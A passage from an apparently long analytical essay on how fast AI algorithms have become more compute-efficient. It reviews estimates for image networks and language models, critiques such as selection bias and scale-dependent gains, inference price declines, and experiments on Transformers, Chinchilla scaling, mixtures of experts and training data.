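Doubling the compute adds 0.154 × ln 2, or 0.107, to C. Each year adds 0.159, about as much as one and a half doublings. At that rate, the compute needed for a given result halves about every eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu repeated the calculation on resampled versions of their data and got an average of nine months.

The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 4 to 25 months. Over seven years, halving every nine months gives a gain of about 650-fold. Halving every 25 months would give about 10-fold, and halving every 4 months about 2-million-fold. The interval includes the two-year doubling of Moore's law, so the estimate does not establish that algorithms improved faster than hardware.

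Erdil and Besiroglu say Hernandez and Brown found a slower rate partly because they used a low accuracy target. That explanation seems incomplete, because the 2022 model gives a halving time of 7.7 months even at 60% accuracy, close to AlexNet's level. The two studies also covered different networks. Erdil and Besiroglu excluded those found by automated search, which leaves out EfficientNet.

As with chess engines, the split of the credit depends on which factor one changes first, so they used Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every possible order. Three of their comparisons show how much the split varies:

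| Networks compared | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 | 71% | 29% | – |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Algorithms contributed more to progress in the early years, when researchers compared networks trained on the same images. Compute and data contributed more later. Most of the algorithmic gains saved compute rather than data, but the gap shrank over time. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that compute may have grown fast enough to reduce the need to save it.

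That would be substitution, but the evidence for it is weak. The paper's formula assumes that algorithms improve at a constant rate, and according to the paper, the data are too poor to show whether the rate changed. A smaller share for algorithms may mean only that compute grew faster.

These estimates are several years old, and most later measurements are of language models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still uses the nine-month figure for ImageNet and a similar one for text. Gundlach and colleagues have shown that gains in language models can depend on the amount of compute and the older model used as the baseline.

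There are signs of the same dependence in vision. Erdil and Besiroglu describe an experiment in which Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, added modern techniques to LeCun's 1989 network and more than halved its error rate without extra compute or data. Those techniques would have helped researchers in 1989. But when Karpathy replaced the network with a miniature Vision Transformer, a newer design behind some of the most accurate networks at the time of the experiment, and kept compute at the 1989 level, the result was poor. Some modern methods became useful only on much larger machines.

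## Language models: estimates from published systems

Hernandez and Brown could retrain a series of image networks because each needed little compute by the standards of 2020. Few organisations can afford to do the same with large language models, so most estimates of their algorithmic progress come from models that developers have already released, as Erdil and Besiroglu's did for image networks. Researchers fit a curve that predicts each model's score from its training compute and release date. If models from 2023 score better than models from 2019 that used the same compute, researchers attribute the difference to the release date and call it algorithmic progress. This difference also includes the effects of better training data and any changes in how developers test their models.

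### A halving every eight months

*Algorithmic progress in language models*, the 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, applied this method to 231 models from 2012 to 2023. The score was the model's loss on Wikipedia articles and another standard collection of text. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so a lower number is better. The starting point was a known formula for the loss L of a language model:

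L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with effective quantities that grow every year even if the physical ones do not:

effective N = N × e^(a × t) and effective D = D × e^(b × t),

where t is the number of years since a starting date, and a and b are rates of progress. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so effective compute grows at the rate a + b and doubles every ln 2/(a + b) years.

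In their preferred version of the formula, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a nearly threefold reduction each year. They compared about 90 versions, and the ten best together gave a halving time of 7.8 months, with an interval from 1.5 to 17.6. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the result as roughly two- to sixfold a year.

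Ho and colleagues extrapolated this rate to a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, while physical compute grew about a million-fold. The total is much less certain than the rate. Over nine years, halving every 14.3 months gives a gain of about 190-fold, and halving every 4.5 months gives about 17 million-fold. Ho and colleagues called the extrapolation naive because no pair of models in their data shows a gain as large as 10,000-fold. They also warned that some recent methods may bring little benefit to small models, in which case nobody could have saved that much compute in 2014.

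The Transformer, introduced in 2017, had an estimated compute-equivalent gain of about 7 over earlier designs, with an interval from 3 to 46. That gain equals nearly two years of progress at the average rate.

### When better developers use more compute, or less

The formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objected that developers' methods differ and that developers choose how much compute to use partly based on how good their methods are. The data contain no measure of a developer's methods. If developers with better methods tend to use more compute, or less, the fitted curve gives a wrong estimate of compute's effect, and therefore of progress.

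An invented dataset shows how large the error can be. A small and a large developer each release one model a year, and every doubling of effective compute adds 10 points to a model's score. Both developers double the efficiency of their methods between the first year and the second, so the true rate of progress is twofold a year. The last three columns give the scores under different assumptions about who has the better methods.

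| Model | Compute | Equal methods | Large developer's twice as good | Small developer's twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, small | 4 | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| Year 1, large | 16 | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| Year 2, small | 16 | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| Year 2, large | 64 | 70 | 80 | 70 |
| Estimated progress | | 2-fold | none | 16-fold |

With equal methods, quadrupling compute raises the score by 20 points within each year, so the curve correctly shows a gain of 10 points per doubling. At 16 units of compute, the score rises from 40 to 50 between the years, which is correctly estimated as equivalent to one doubling of compute.

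If the large developer has the better methods, quadrupling compute appears to raise the score by 30 points, or 15 per doubling. Both models that used 16 units scored 50, so the curve shows no progress. If the small developer has the better methods, quadrupling compute appears to raise the score by only 10 points, or 5 per doubling. The score at 16 units rises by 20 points, which on this curve equals four doublings of compute, or a 16-fold gain.

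Estimates like Ho and colleagues' are too low if well-funded developers also have the best methods. They are too high only if developers with better methods tend to use less compute. Whitfill finds both patterns plausible. A company with the largest datasets probably also has the most skilled data engineers, but a company whose methods let it beat its rivals with a modest amount of data has little reason to pay for more.

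Good methods and compute are complements in the first pattern and substitutes in the second. Correcting the estimate requires knowing which relation dominates, so the estimate can hardly be evidence for either.

Whitfill offers one piece of evidence that the estimate is too high. The exponent β in the formula describes how quickly the loss falls as training data grows. Experiments with fixed methods give a β of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. The rate of progress in using data is the yearly improvement divided by β, so a β nine times too small overstates that rate by the same factor. If the whole estimate were wrong by that much, required compute would halve about every six years, an improvement of about 12% a year.

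Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, because the exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the models in their data. In Whitfill's simulations, which used the real dataset sizes and dates, a true rate of 45% a year appeared as 16.5% or 93%, depending on whether better methods went with more data or less. The exact figures depend on how much Whitfill assumes developers' methods differ.

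### Compute, shared progress and "secret sauce"

One partial remedy is to estimate each developer's efficiency separately. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, did this for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The scores came from MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. For a score y between 0 and 1, adjusted for guessing, they fitted

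ln(y/(1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log10(compute) + period + developer + remainder.

The left-hand side is the score's log-odds, which keeps rising where the score itself flattens near 100%. The period term measures progress that all developers share, and the developer term measures any lasting advantage of one company, which Mertens and colleagues call its "secret sauce". Dividing a term by 0.79 gives the equivalent increase in compute, in powers of ten. The term for the last period, from mid-2024 to early 2025, is 0.69, so shared progress since the first period had the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or 7.5. Measured between the midpoints of the two periods, that is about 3.5-fold a year.

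The estimated 7.5-fold gain is uncertain. The term for the middle period, from late 2023 to mid-2024, is just as large, so the regression shows no shared progress after that period. When the sample is limited to the 122 models from major developers, the gain falls to about 2.2-fold and is statistically indistinguishable from no progress.

Developers differed far more in how efficiently they used compute. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek was 2.3 times as efficient and Microsoft about 60 times, and the largest advantage was 61-fold. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are too imprecise to rank. Even within one company, models near the top of the efficiency range used compute 41 times as efficiently as models near the bottom. The assumption that every developer has the same methods in a given year is therefore badly wrong. Including a separate term for each developer corrects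 for lasting differences between companies, but not for differences between one company's models, so some of the bias Whitfill described may remain.

At the frontier, compute mattered more than all of this. The best model in the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30%, and the best in the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 85% with about 5,000 times as much compute. Mertens and colleagues also tracked the smallest model from a major developer that could score 15%. The compute needed to reach that score fell 50-fold, or nearly 8,000-fold if small developers are included. The table shows how much each source contributed to the change in log-odds for the best models and for the smallest models from major developers.

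| Source of change | Best model | Smallest model scoring 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's advantage | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total (rounded) | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Extra compute alone could account for the whole rise in the best score. The negative entry for GPT-4.5 reflects that it was a rather inefficient model by OpenAI's standards. Among the small models, shared progress and the developers' own methods together made up for the reduction in compute.

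Developers rarely publish how much compute they used to train their largest models, so Mertens and colleagues relied on outside estimates for some of them. When they left those models out, compute was still the main source of progress at the frontier. They also excluded reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because the data did not include the compute used in doing so. Their results therefore provide little evidence about one of the main changes in language models since late 2024.

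### Tenfold a year, within a factor of five

In a 2026 review for Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho compared the published estimates and made a best guess that the compute needed for a given capability falls 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. The central estimates in the review range from 3-fold to 20-fold a year. Ho called Whitfill's objection to the 2024 paper "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" and gave a wider interval for that paper's rate with updated data, from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

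Noise explains part of the disagreement between estimates. Some studies pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fit a trend to them. Few models qualify, so a single pair can produce an absurd rate. For example, GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month later with roughly a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million, in a year.

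The studies also measure different things. Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate covers pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Ho's tenfold guess also covers post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions or reason, which can greatly raise exam scores. A developer can also train a model specifically for the exams, which makes progress look faster than it is on other tasks.

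Studies also differ in whether they look at new records or at later models that match old ones. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which is called distillation. Suppose a company spends 1,000 units of compute on a model that scores 70%, a record. A year later it uses that model's answers to train a small one, which also scores 70% but takes only 20 units. A study of the compute needed to score 70% would find a 50-fold gain. But the company could not have set the record with 20 units, because the small model depended on the large one. Over the same year, its methods for setting the next record may have become only three times as efficient.

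Developers can save compute by training a small model to imitate a larger one, called its teacher. In an early example, DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of BERT's training compute, according to Ho's review. Researchers usually count only the compute spent on the small model. Mertens and colleagues include teacher models in a developer's "secret sauce", so some of the 61-fold advantage may reflect compute spent on the teachers.

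If efficiency improved tenfold a year, it would have risen a million-fold in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho found it hard to attribute a gain that large to the differences between the two designs, and suspected that much of it came from better training data and from methods whose benefits grow with compute.

A comparison in Steven Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from February 2026, suggests slower progress. Training GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000. Seven years later, Andrej Karpathy's nanochat matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, which leaves a factor of about 100 for everything else, or slightly less than a doubling each year. A halving every 8.4 months would have produced a 1,000-fold gain over the same period. However, the comparison covers only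 one pair of small models, and the tests differ from those in the 2024 paper.

### The price of running a model

The cost of running a language model, as distinct from training it, has fallen quickly. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) found that the price of a given level of performance on five tests had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) put this at six times the rate at which compute became cheaper. In one example, repeated in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026), OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond, an exam in PhD-level science, in January 2025 for about 30 cents a question. By mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna scored about the same for 0.04 cents a question.

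Prices can fall for reasons other than better algorithms, such as cheaper chips or smaller profit margins. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to remove both effects, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They calculated the cost of completing a whole test instead of the price per token (a short piece of text), because newer models often write far more tokens to reach an answer. By this measure, the price of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, based on the price per token, had found declines of 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the task and the score.

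To exclude profit margins, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which any company can download and sell access to, so competition keeps prices close to costs. Among the open-weight models that offered the best value, the price of a given score on GPQA Diamond fell 4.6-fold a year. They assumed that hardware prices fall 30% a year, so a dollar buys 1/0.7, or 1.43, times as much computation each year. Dividing 4.6 by 1.43 gives an estimate of 3.2-fold a year for improvements in algorithms, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6.8. The estimate from a mathematics test was 3.3-fold a year.

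The threefold figure describes the models with the best value, not the typical model. When Gundlach and colleagues included all open-weight models, they found no improvement on GPQA Diamond after allowing for hardware. They reasonably suggest that this is because many developers design models for speed or for other tasks, rather than to score well on this exam at low cost.

Threefold a year is close to Ho and colleagues' rate for training, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats the two as agreeing. It averages four estimates of efficiency and gives half the weight to the price of running models. Byrnes thinks the agreement is a coincidence and that the running price falls mainly because of distillation. As the largest models improve, developers use them to train better small models, which reach scores that used to require a large one. He says he is not an expert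 and has no measurement of distillation's share, but the explanation fits one pattern in the prices. They fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that distillation may be one reason. Another may be mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token.

If Byrnes is right, much of this efficiency depends on large amounts of hardware, since somebody must first train the large model. Developers can also make a small model cheaper to run by training it for much longer than would otherwise make sense. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that 10 to 100 times more training compute can cut the cost of running a model by about a factor of 10. The extra training may be worthwhile for a company that answers billions of questions, and a study of running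 prices would count the lower price as algorithmic progress.

Although language models have become cheaper to run, spending on the best ones has not fallen. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on a test rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year, because the models became larger and produced longer reasoning. When they held the cost of the test constant, the best-value models improved about half as fast on GPQA Diamond. As with Windows, developers used much of the saving to do more work on each task.

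### The date is not a cause

Even if the eight-month halving is correct, it does not show which of the three relations between hardware and efficiency holds, because the fitted curve would look the same under each.

Ho and colleagues' data provide a rough test of whether abundant hardware makes researchers neglect efficiency. If it does, algorithmic progress should have slowed after the compute used to train language models rose sharply around 2018 and 2019. Ho and colleagues compared the rates of progress before and after each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster in the later period in every comparison, but usually only slightly, and the data were too sparse to rule out a modest slowdown or speedup.

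As in image recognition, the share of progress due to algorithms fell. It was about 41% between a 2012 network and a 2016 one, but only 7% between an early Transformer from 2018 and GPT-3. Ho and colleagues think this is most likely because compute grew faster, not because algorithms improved more slowly.

Whitfill suggests two ways around the problem. Researchers could randomly assign compute or methods in experiments, or look for an outside event that changed how much compute some developers had without changing the quality of their methods.

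## Language models: experiments that retrain old recipes

Researchers can avoid the problem Whitfill described by training the models themselves, because they then choose how much compute each method gets. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models with methods from before 2017, about 2017 and the early 2020s. They used the same collection of web text throughout and compared how much compute each method needed to reach the same loss. The final runs took three days on eight graphics chips. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, and GPT-3 had about 6,000 times as many.

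The oldest method used an LSTM (long short-term memory), the leading design for language models before the Transformer. An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and keeps a memory of fixed size. At each token, small learned units called gates control how much of the memory to erase, what to add to it and what to use for the next prediction. A name from 100 tokens ago helps the prediction only if it is still in memory after 100 updates. A Transformer instead keeps a record of every earlier token. A step called attention compares the current token with each record and draws most on the relevant ones.

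During training, a Transformer can also process all the tokens of a text at once, whereas an LSTM must process them one at a time. This makes the Transformer much better suited to graphics chips. Gundlach and colleagues counted operations rather than hours, so their figures exclude this advantage.

### Gains that do not multiply

To find out what each newer component contributes, Gundlach and colleagues took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and put back one older component at a time. They then measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

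| Component | What it does | Gain from the newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Activation function | Reshapes the numbers inside a layer | 1.17 |
| Position encoding | Tells the model the order of the tokens | 1.44 |
| Normalisation | Keeps the numbers in a workable range | 1.87 |
| Learning-rate schedule | Sets how fast the weights change during training | under 1.05 |
| Optimiser | Turns errors into changes to the weights | 1.67 |

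Multiplying such gains overstates their combined effect. The separate gains from the first four changes multiply to 3.55, but when Gundlach and colleagues reversed all four at once, the curves they fitted to the results gave a factor of 1.33, and individual training runs gave 2.7. For the whole step from the LSTM to the modern Transformer, the separate gains multiply to 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9.

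Gundlach and colleagues compare removing one component from a modern recipe to putting a Ford Model T engine into a modern car. The car might run worse than a Model T did, because its parts don't suit one another. Removing the component can likewise make it look more important than it was when researchers adopted it. Published claims should also be discounted, because the papers that introduced these improvements reported much larger gains than later papers that tested them as one option among several.

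### A lead that grows with compute

The factor of 7.9 applies to very small models. At the upper end of the experiments, an LSTM needed 29 times as much compute as a modern Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues fitted a curve of this form to each design:

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

Here C is compute, 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model can avoid, and α describes how quickly the rest falls as compute grows. They found an α of 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Ten times as much compute therefore removes 19% of the avoidable loss in the modern Transformer but only 14% in the LSTM. The Transformer with the older components had an α of 0.089, so the changes since 2017 helped by nearly the same factor at every size they tested.

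A difference in slope can make a single invention look like years of steady progress. Suppose the avoidable loss is C^(−0.10) for an old design and C^(−0.15) for a new one. To match a new model that used C units of compute, the old design needs C^1.5 units, because (C^1.5)^(−0.10) equals C^(−0.15). The gain is C^1.5 divided by C, or the square root of C. Now suppose developers adopt the new design in the first year and then quadruple their compute every year:

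| Year | Compute used | Compute the old design would need | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| 2 | 16 | 64 | 4 |
| 3 | 64 | 512 | 8 |
| 4 | 256 | 4,096 | 16 |

Efficiency seems to double every year, although nobody improves the algorithm after the first year. If developers had kept using 4 units, the gain would have stayed at 2. A researcher would find no progress at all by comparing each model with the new design instead of the old one. Measuring the compute needed to reach a fixed loss, as Hernandez and Brown did for AlexNet's accuracy, would show only one jump, in the first year.

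With real designs, too, the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of modern Transformers whose compute grows 4.2-fold a year, the historical rate for leading models. Each model uses a mixture of experts, which they assumed doubles efficiency at every scale. Measured against LSTMs, the efficiency of these models rises by 63% a year. Measured against Transformers without the mixture of experts, the gain is always twofold, so the yearly rate is zero. Both rates are correct, and neither reflects a new idea, because only the amount of compute changes across the series.

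In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes concludes that the eight-month halving time from published models is mostly an artefact of this kind. The Transformer is arguably thousands of times as efficient as an LSTM on a large enough machine, which is a real gain, but one that depended on somebody building the machine. The halving time is therefore a poor guide to how much algorithms would have improved if compute had stayed constant.

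### From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla

A second change also gained value as compute grew. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule for dividing a growing compute budget between a larger model and more training text. It put most of the increase into size:

parameters N = 3.6 × 10^(−6) × C^0.73

tokens of text D = 46,000 × C^0.27

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two should grow at about the same rate, and they trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate it. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the value of this correction without training anything. They used the loss formula that Ho and colleagues had adapted, with Hoffmann and colleagues' estimates of the constants:

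L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Any budget allows many combinations of N and D, and the one with the lowest loss has N growing as C^0.45 and D as C^0.55. Inserting Kaplan's N and D into the formula instead gives the loss that a developer would get by following the old rule. With 10^23 operations, the formulas give these results:

| | Kaplan's rule | Best division |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 222 billion | 15 billion |
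| Tokens of text | 75 billion | 1.1 trillion |
| Loss from limited size | 0.056 | 0.142 |
| Loss from limited text | 0.371 | 0.173 |
| Avoidable loss | 0.427 | 0.315 |

Kaplan's rule produces a huge model trained on too little text. The best division of compute between model size and text could reach the same loss, 0.427 above the minimum, with about a seventh of the compute. The gain, meaning the factor by which the best division reduces the compute needed, depends on the budget. It is close to 1 at 10^19 operations, where the two rules agree almost exactly, 1.8 at 10^21 and about 18 at 10^24. For very large budgets, nearly all the excess loss under Kaplan's rule comes from the shortage of text, and the gain grows roughly as the square root of compute.

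The original error arose partly because Kaplan and colleagues used small models, did not count all of the parameters and used the same warm-up period for every training run. Byrnes suggests that the correction took until 2022 because the mistake mattered little until training runs became very large, and because finding it took many expensive runs. If so, more hardware made the correction more valuable and easier to find.

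### Adding up a decade

Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to the compute that leading models used in 2023. They estimated that at that scale, a 2023 recipe was 3,360 times as efficient as an LSTM of the kind available in 2012. Measured in logarithms, 88% of this gain comes from the switch to Transformers and the correction of Kaplan's rule, which together multiply efficiency by about 1,270. All other changes multiply it by about 2.6.

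At 10^16 operations, near the scale of the experiments, the total gain from a decade of new algorithms is only about 20-fold. Moore's law, with a doubling every two years, would bring a 32-fold gain over the same period. Someone who kept training models of that size would have gained more from new chips than from new algorithms.

These figures come from the revised version of the paper. Commentators often quote the earlier version, which gave gains of 6,930-fold up to 2023 and 21,400-fold up to 2025. For example, *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research organisation Forethought, compares the 21,400-fold gain with the 155-fold gain that the same changes would have produced if compute had stayed at 10^18 operations. Efficiency would then have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7, and nearly all of that slower progress would still have come from the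 switch to Transformers.

Forethought also argues that growing compute makes such improvements easier to discover. On tiny models, careful tuning of an LSTM might obscure much of the Transformer's advantage. On the machines of 2026, a badly built Transformer might beat an LSTM by a factor of 100 rather than the 1,000 a good one would achieve, but the gap would still be obvious. Hardware would then be leading researchers to better algorithms, as Hanson proposed. Forethought's argument is not based on a measurement of this effect, however, and researchers found the Transformer in 2017, when compute budgets were small by today's standards.

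### How far to trust the extrapolation

The estimate for 2023 extends curves from tiny models over several orders of magnitude, so small errors in slope can change it greatly. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the LSTM's slope and the Transformer's by 25% in either direction. When they kept the loss at 10^16 operations at its measured value, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. A cruder version of the test, which also changes the predicted losses within the experiments, gave a range of 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. The switch to Transformers and the correction of Kaplan's rule accounted for most of the gain in every case, so the paper's conclusion about the sources of the gain is more reliable than its estimate of the total.

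The comparison also depends on how well the LSTM was set up. Researchers spent years learning to scale Transformers but have published very little on scaling LSTMs. The best LSTM recipes from before 2017 used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to stop it from memorising a small dataset. Dropout does harm when web text is plentiful. Turning it off lowered one experimental LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. On the LSTM's fitted curve, that improvement would otherwise take about eight times as much compute, which is as large as the Transformer's whole measured lead on small models. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate at each of 11 sizes and checked that a two-layer LSTM did worse than their one-layer version, but they accept that better settings may exist.

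Better settings would change the slope only if they improved large LSTMs more than small ones. Earlier findings are mixed, according to Gundlach and colleagues' summary. Droppo and Elibol found that Transformers scale more steeply than LSTMs on speech, while Bansal and colleagues found little difference between several designs, including one that combined the two.

Later work shows that models that read one token at a time can scale well. Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, compared a Transformer like Meta's Llama 2 with the xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM. They trained 672 models with between 80 million and 7 billion parameters. The xLSTM had the lower loss at every compute budget, over a range of almost five orders of magnitude. The compute needed for a Transformer's attention grows with the square of the text's length, whereas the xLSTM's memory needs the same compute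 for each token. The compute saved can go into a larger model.

Beck and colleagues have an interest in the result, since one of them, Sepp Hochreiter, co-invented the original LSTM. Most of their runs also used sequences of 8,192 tokens, a length at which attention needs a lot of computation, while Gundlach and colleagues used sequences of 128. Even so, the result suggests that the shallow slope is specific to the LSTMs of the 2010s and not shared by the whole family. It doesn't show that better tuning would have steepened the slope for those LSTMs, because the xLSTM has a new kind of memory, can process tokens in parallel during training and takes much of its layout from the Transformer.

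### Mixtures of experts

The constant factor of 2 for mixtures of experts is probably wrong. In a dense Transformer, every token passes through the whole network. A mixture-of-experts model replaces some of its layers with many separate small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The model can store far more without doing more arithmetic per token. Gundlach and colleagues took the factor from earlier papers and did not test such models, which are hard to train at small sizes.

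In *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) estimated a much larger gain. By their calculation, a mixture-of-experts model trained with 10^20 operations matches a dense model trained with 20 times as many, and at 10^25 operations the factor exceeds 40. They trained over 100 models, none with more than 3.7 billion parameters, so the figure for 10^25 is again an extrapolation.

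An earlier study had concluded the opposite, that dense models overtake mixtures of experts once both are large enough. Krajewski and colleagues attribute that result to the study's use of 130 billion training tokens for every model, whatever its size. Mixtures of experts need more text before their advantage appears, and the largest models of both kinds were trained on far too little. When larger models are trained on more text, the advantage of mixtures of experts grows with size. The mistake resembles Kaplan's because in both cases a rule that held for small models failed for large ones.

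Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models at the Chinese company Ant Group for *Towards Greater Leverage*. They found that the efficiency gain of mixture-of-experts models over dense ones grows with compute and with the share of experts that each token leaves unused. They predicted a more than sevenfold gain at 10^22 operations. To test this, they trained a model with 17.5 billion parameters, of which each token uses only 0.85 billion, on a trillion tokens. It did slightly better than a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same text, and it used less than a seventh of the compute.

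Krajewski and colleagues estimate a gain nearly three times as large as Tian and colleagues do, at a hundredth of the compute. Both groups found that the gain grows with scale, but the growth is slow. In Krajewski and colleagues' estimate, it doubles over a 100,000-fold increase in compute, while the Transformer's lead over the LSTM nearly quadrupled over about a hundredfold increase. The gain may not always grow with scale. The theoretical paper *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) works out when extra experts mainly improve a model by a constant factor.

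If the gain does grow, even more of the decade's progress depended on growing compute than Gundlach and colleagues calculated. Mixtures of experts also need more memory. Ant Group's model does a seventh of the arithmetic of its dense counterpart but has nearly three times as many parameters, and the chips must hold all of them in memory.

### Better data or better recipes

Gundlach and colleagues held the training text constant, so their experiments don't measure gains from better data. Loss is also a poor measure of those gains, because a model trained on encyclopaedia articles will predict encyclopaedia articles well whether or not it is more useful.

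An experiment from September 2026 measured the effects of data and training recipes separately. The experimenters chose one public recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained a model with each of the 49 combinations. The recipes covered the model's design, optimiser and settings, and ran from GPT-2 in 2019 to OLMo 2 in 2025. The datasets ran from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, which draws on scrapes of the whole web and uses a trained classifier to keep the pages most likely to improve a model. Each model's score was its average over ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice.

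At 10^19 operations, the 2025 dataset gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 over the 2019 one, or 51% a year, and the 2025 recipe gave a gain of 3.7, or 24% a year. Changing both together gave a gain of about 15 over the six years, or 57% a year, far less than the 44 expected from multiplying the separate gains. The experimenters regard the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent, because adding a recipe's effect to a dataset's effect explains 88% of the variation in test scores. But that result concerns scores, and the separate savings in compute evidently do not multiply, just as they did not in the experiments on components.

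"Better data" here means data that suits the tests. A dataset called the Pile did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because it contains a lot of computer code, patents and legal opinions, which hardly help with general multiple-choice questions. Recipes were also hard to rank, since one newer recipe scored below GPT-2's at the largest budget but predicted unseen text better. The experimenters could tune little besides the learning rate, and they think the gain from recipes is more uncertain than their error bars show.

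Commercial models provide similar evidence. Alibaba's Qwen3, from 2025, has almost the same design and training set-up as Llama 2, from 2023, but performs far better. Much of the difference probably comes from Qwen3's training data, which includes large amounts of machine-written mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages and might still do better on questions about old internet forums, a topic few benchmarks cover. Byrnes notes that AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on material written by human experts, and infers that it must improve their best models, though he cannot say by how much.

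The advantage of carefully chosen text may shrink as compute grows. Small models have little capacity, so poor text harms them more than it harms large models. A large training run may also have to repeat a heavily filtered dataset many times. Forethought cites a paper, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which found that filtering helps when compute is limited, but that with enough compute it is best to filter nothing. If so, more compute substitutes for choosing data well, whereas it made the Transformer more valuable. The experiment with 49 combinations stopped at 10^19 operations, too few to test this.

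### Making more compute usable

The experimenters think model research mainly let developers use more compute, and that efficiency gains at a given amount of compute were secondary. They therefore reject the conclusion that data mattered three times as much as research on models. As networks and clusters get larger, the signals used to adjust each weight can grow uncontrollably or shrink to almost nothing, memory can run out, and training can become impossibly slow. Much research on models removed such obstacles.

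Gundlach and colleagues similarly note that, in their own experiments, several changes that saved few operations made training more stable. FlashAttention, a way of arranging the attention calculation to move less data, saves time and energy without reducing the number of operations. Methods for splitting one model among many chips make the largest training runs possible. Byrnes also cites the changes that let models handle long texts. In the original Transformer, long texts took so much memory that chips spent almost all their time waiting. A 2019 modification solved this but made the model's predictions worse, and later modifications recovered most of the lost quality.

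A compute-equivalent gain cannot measure this kind of progress. Suppose an old recipe breaks down whenever a training run exceeds 10^22 operations, and a new one works at 10^25. At small budgets the two perform equally well, so an experiment at that scale would measure a gain of 1. At 10^25, no amount of compute would make the old recipe match the new one, so the gain is undefined. This kind of research is very valuable to someone with 100,000 chips but useless to someone with a small computer, so it is a complement to hardware in the strictest sense.

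### A rough check with nanochat

Karpathy's nanochat, which matches GPT-2's test scores at about one six-hundredth of the cost, offers a rough check on these results. Byrnes suggests how the saving might divide up:

| Source | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Optimisation for particular chips | 2.5 |
| Better data | 8 |

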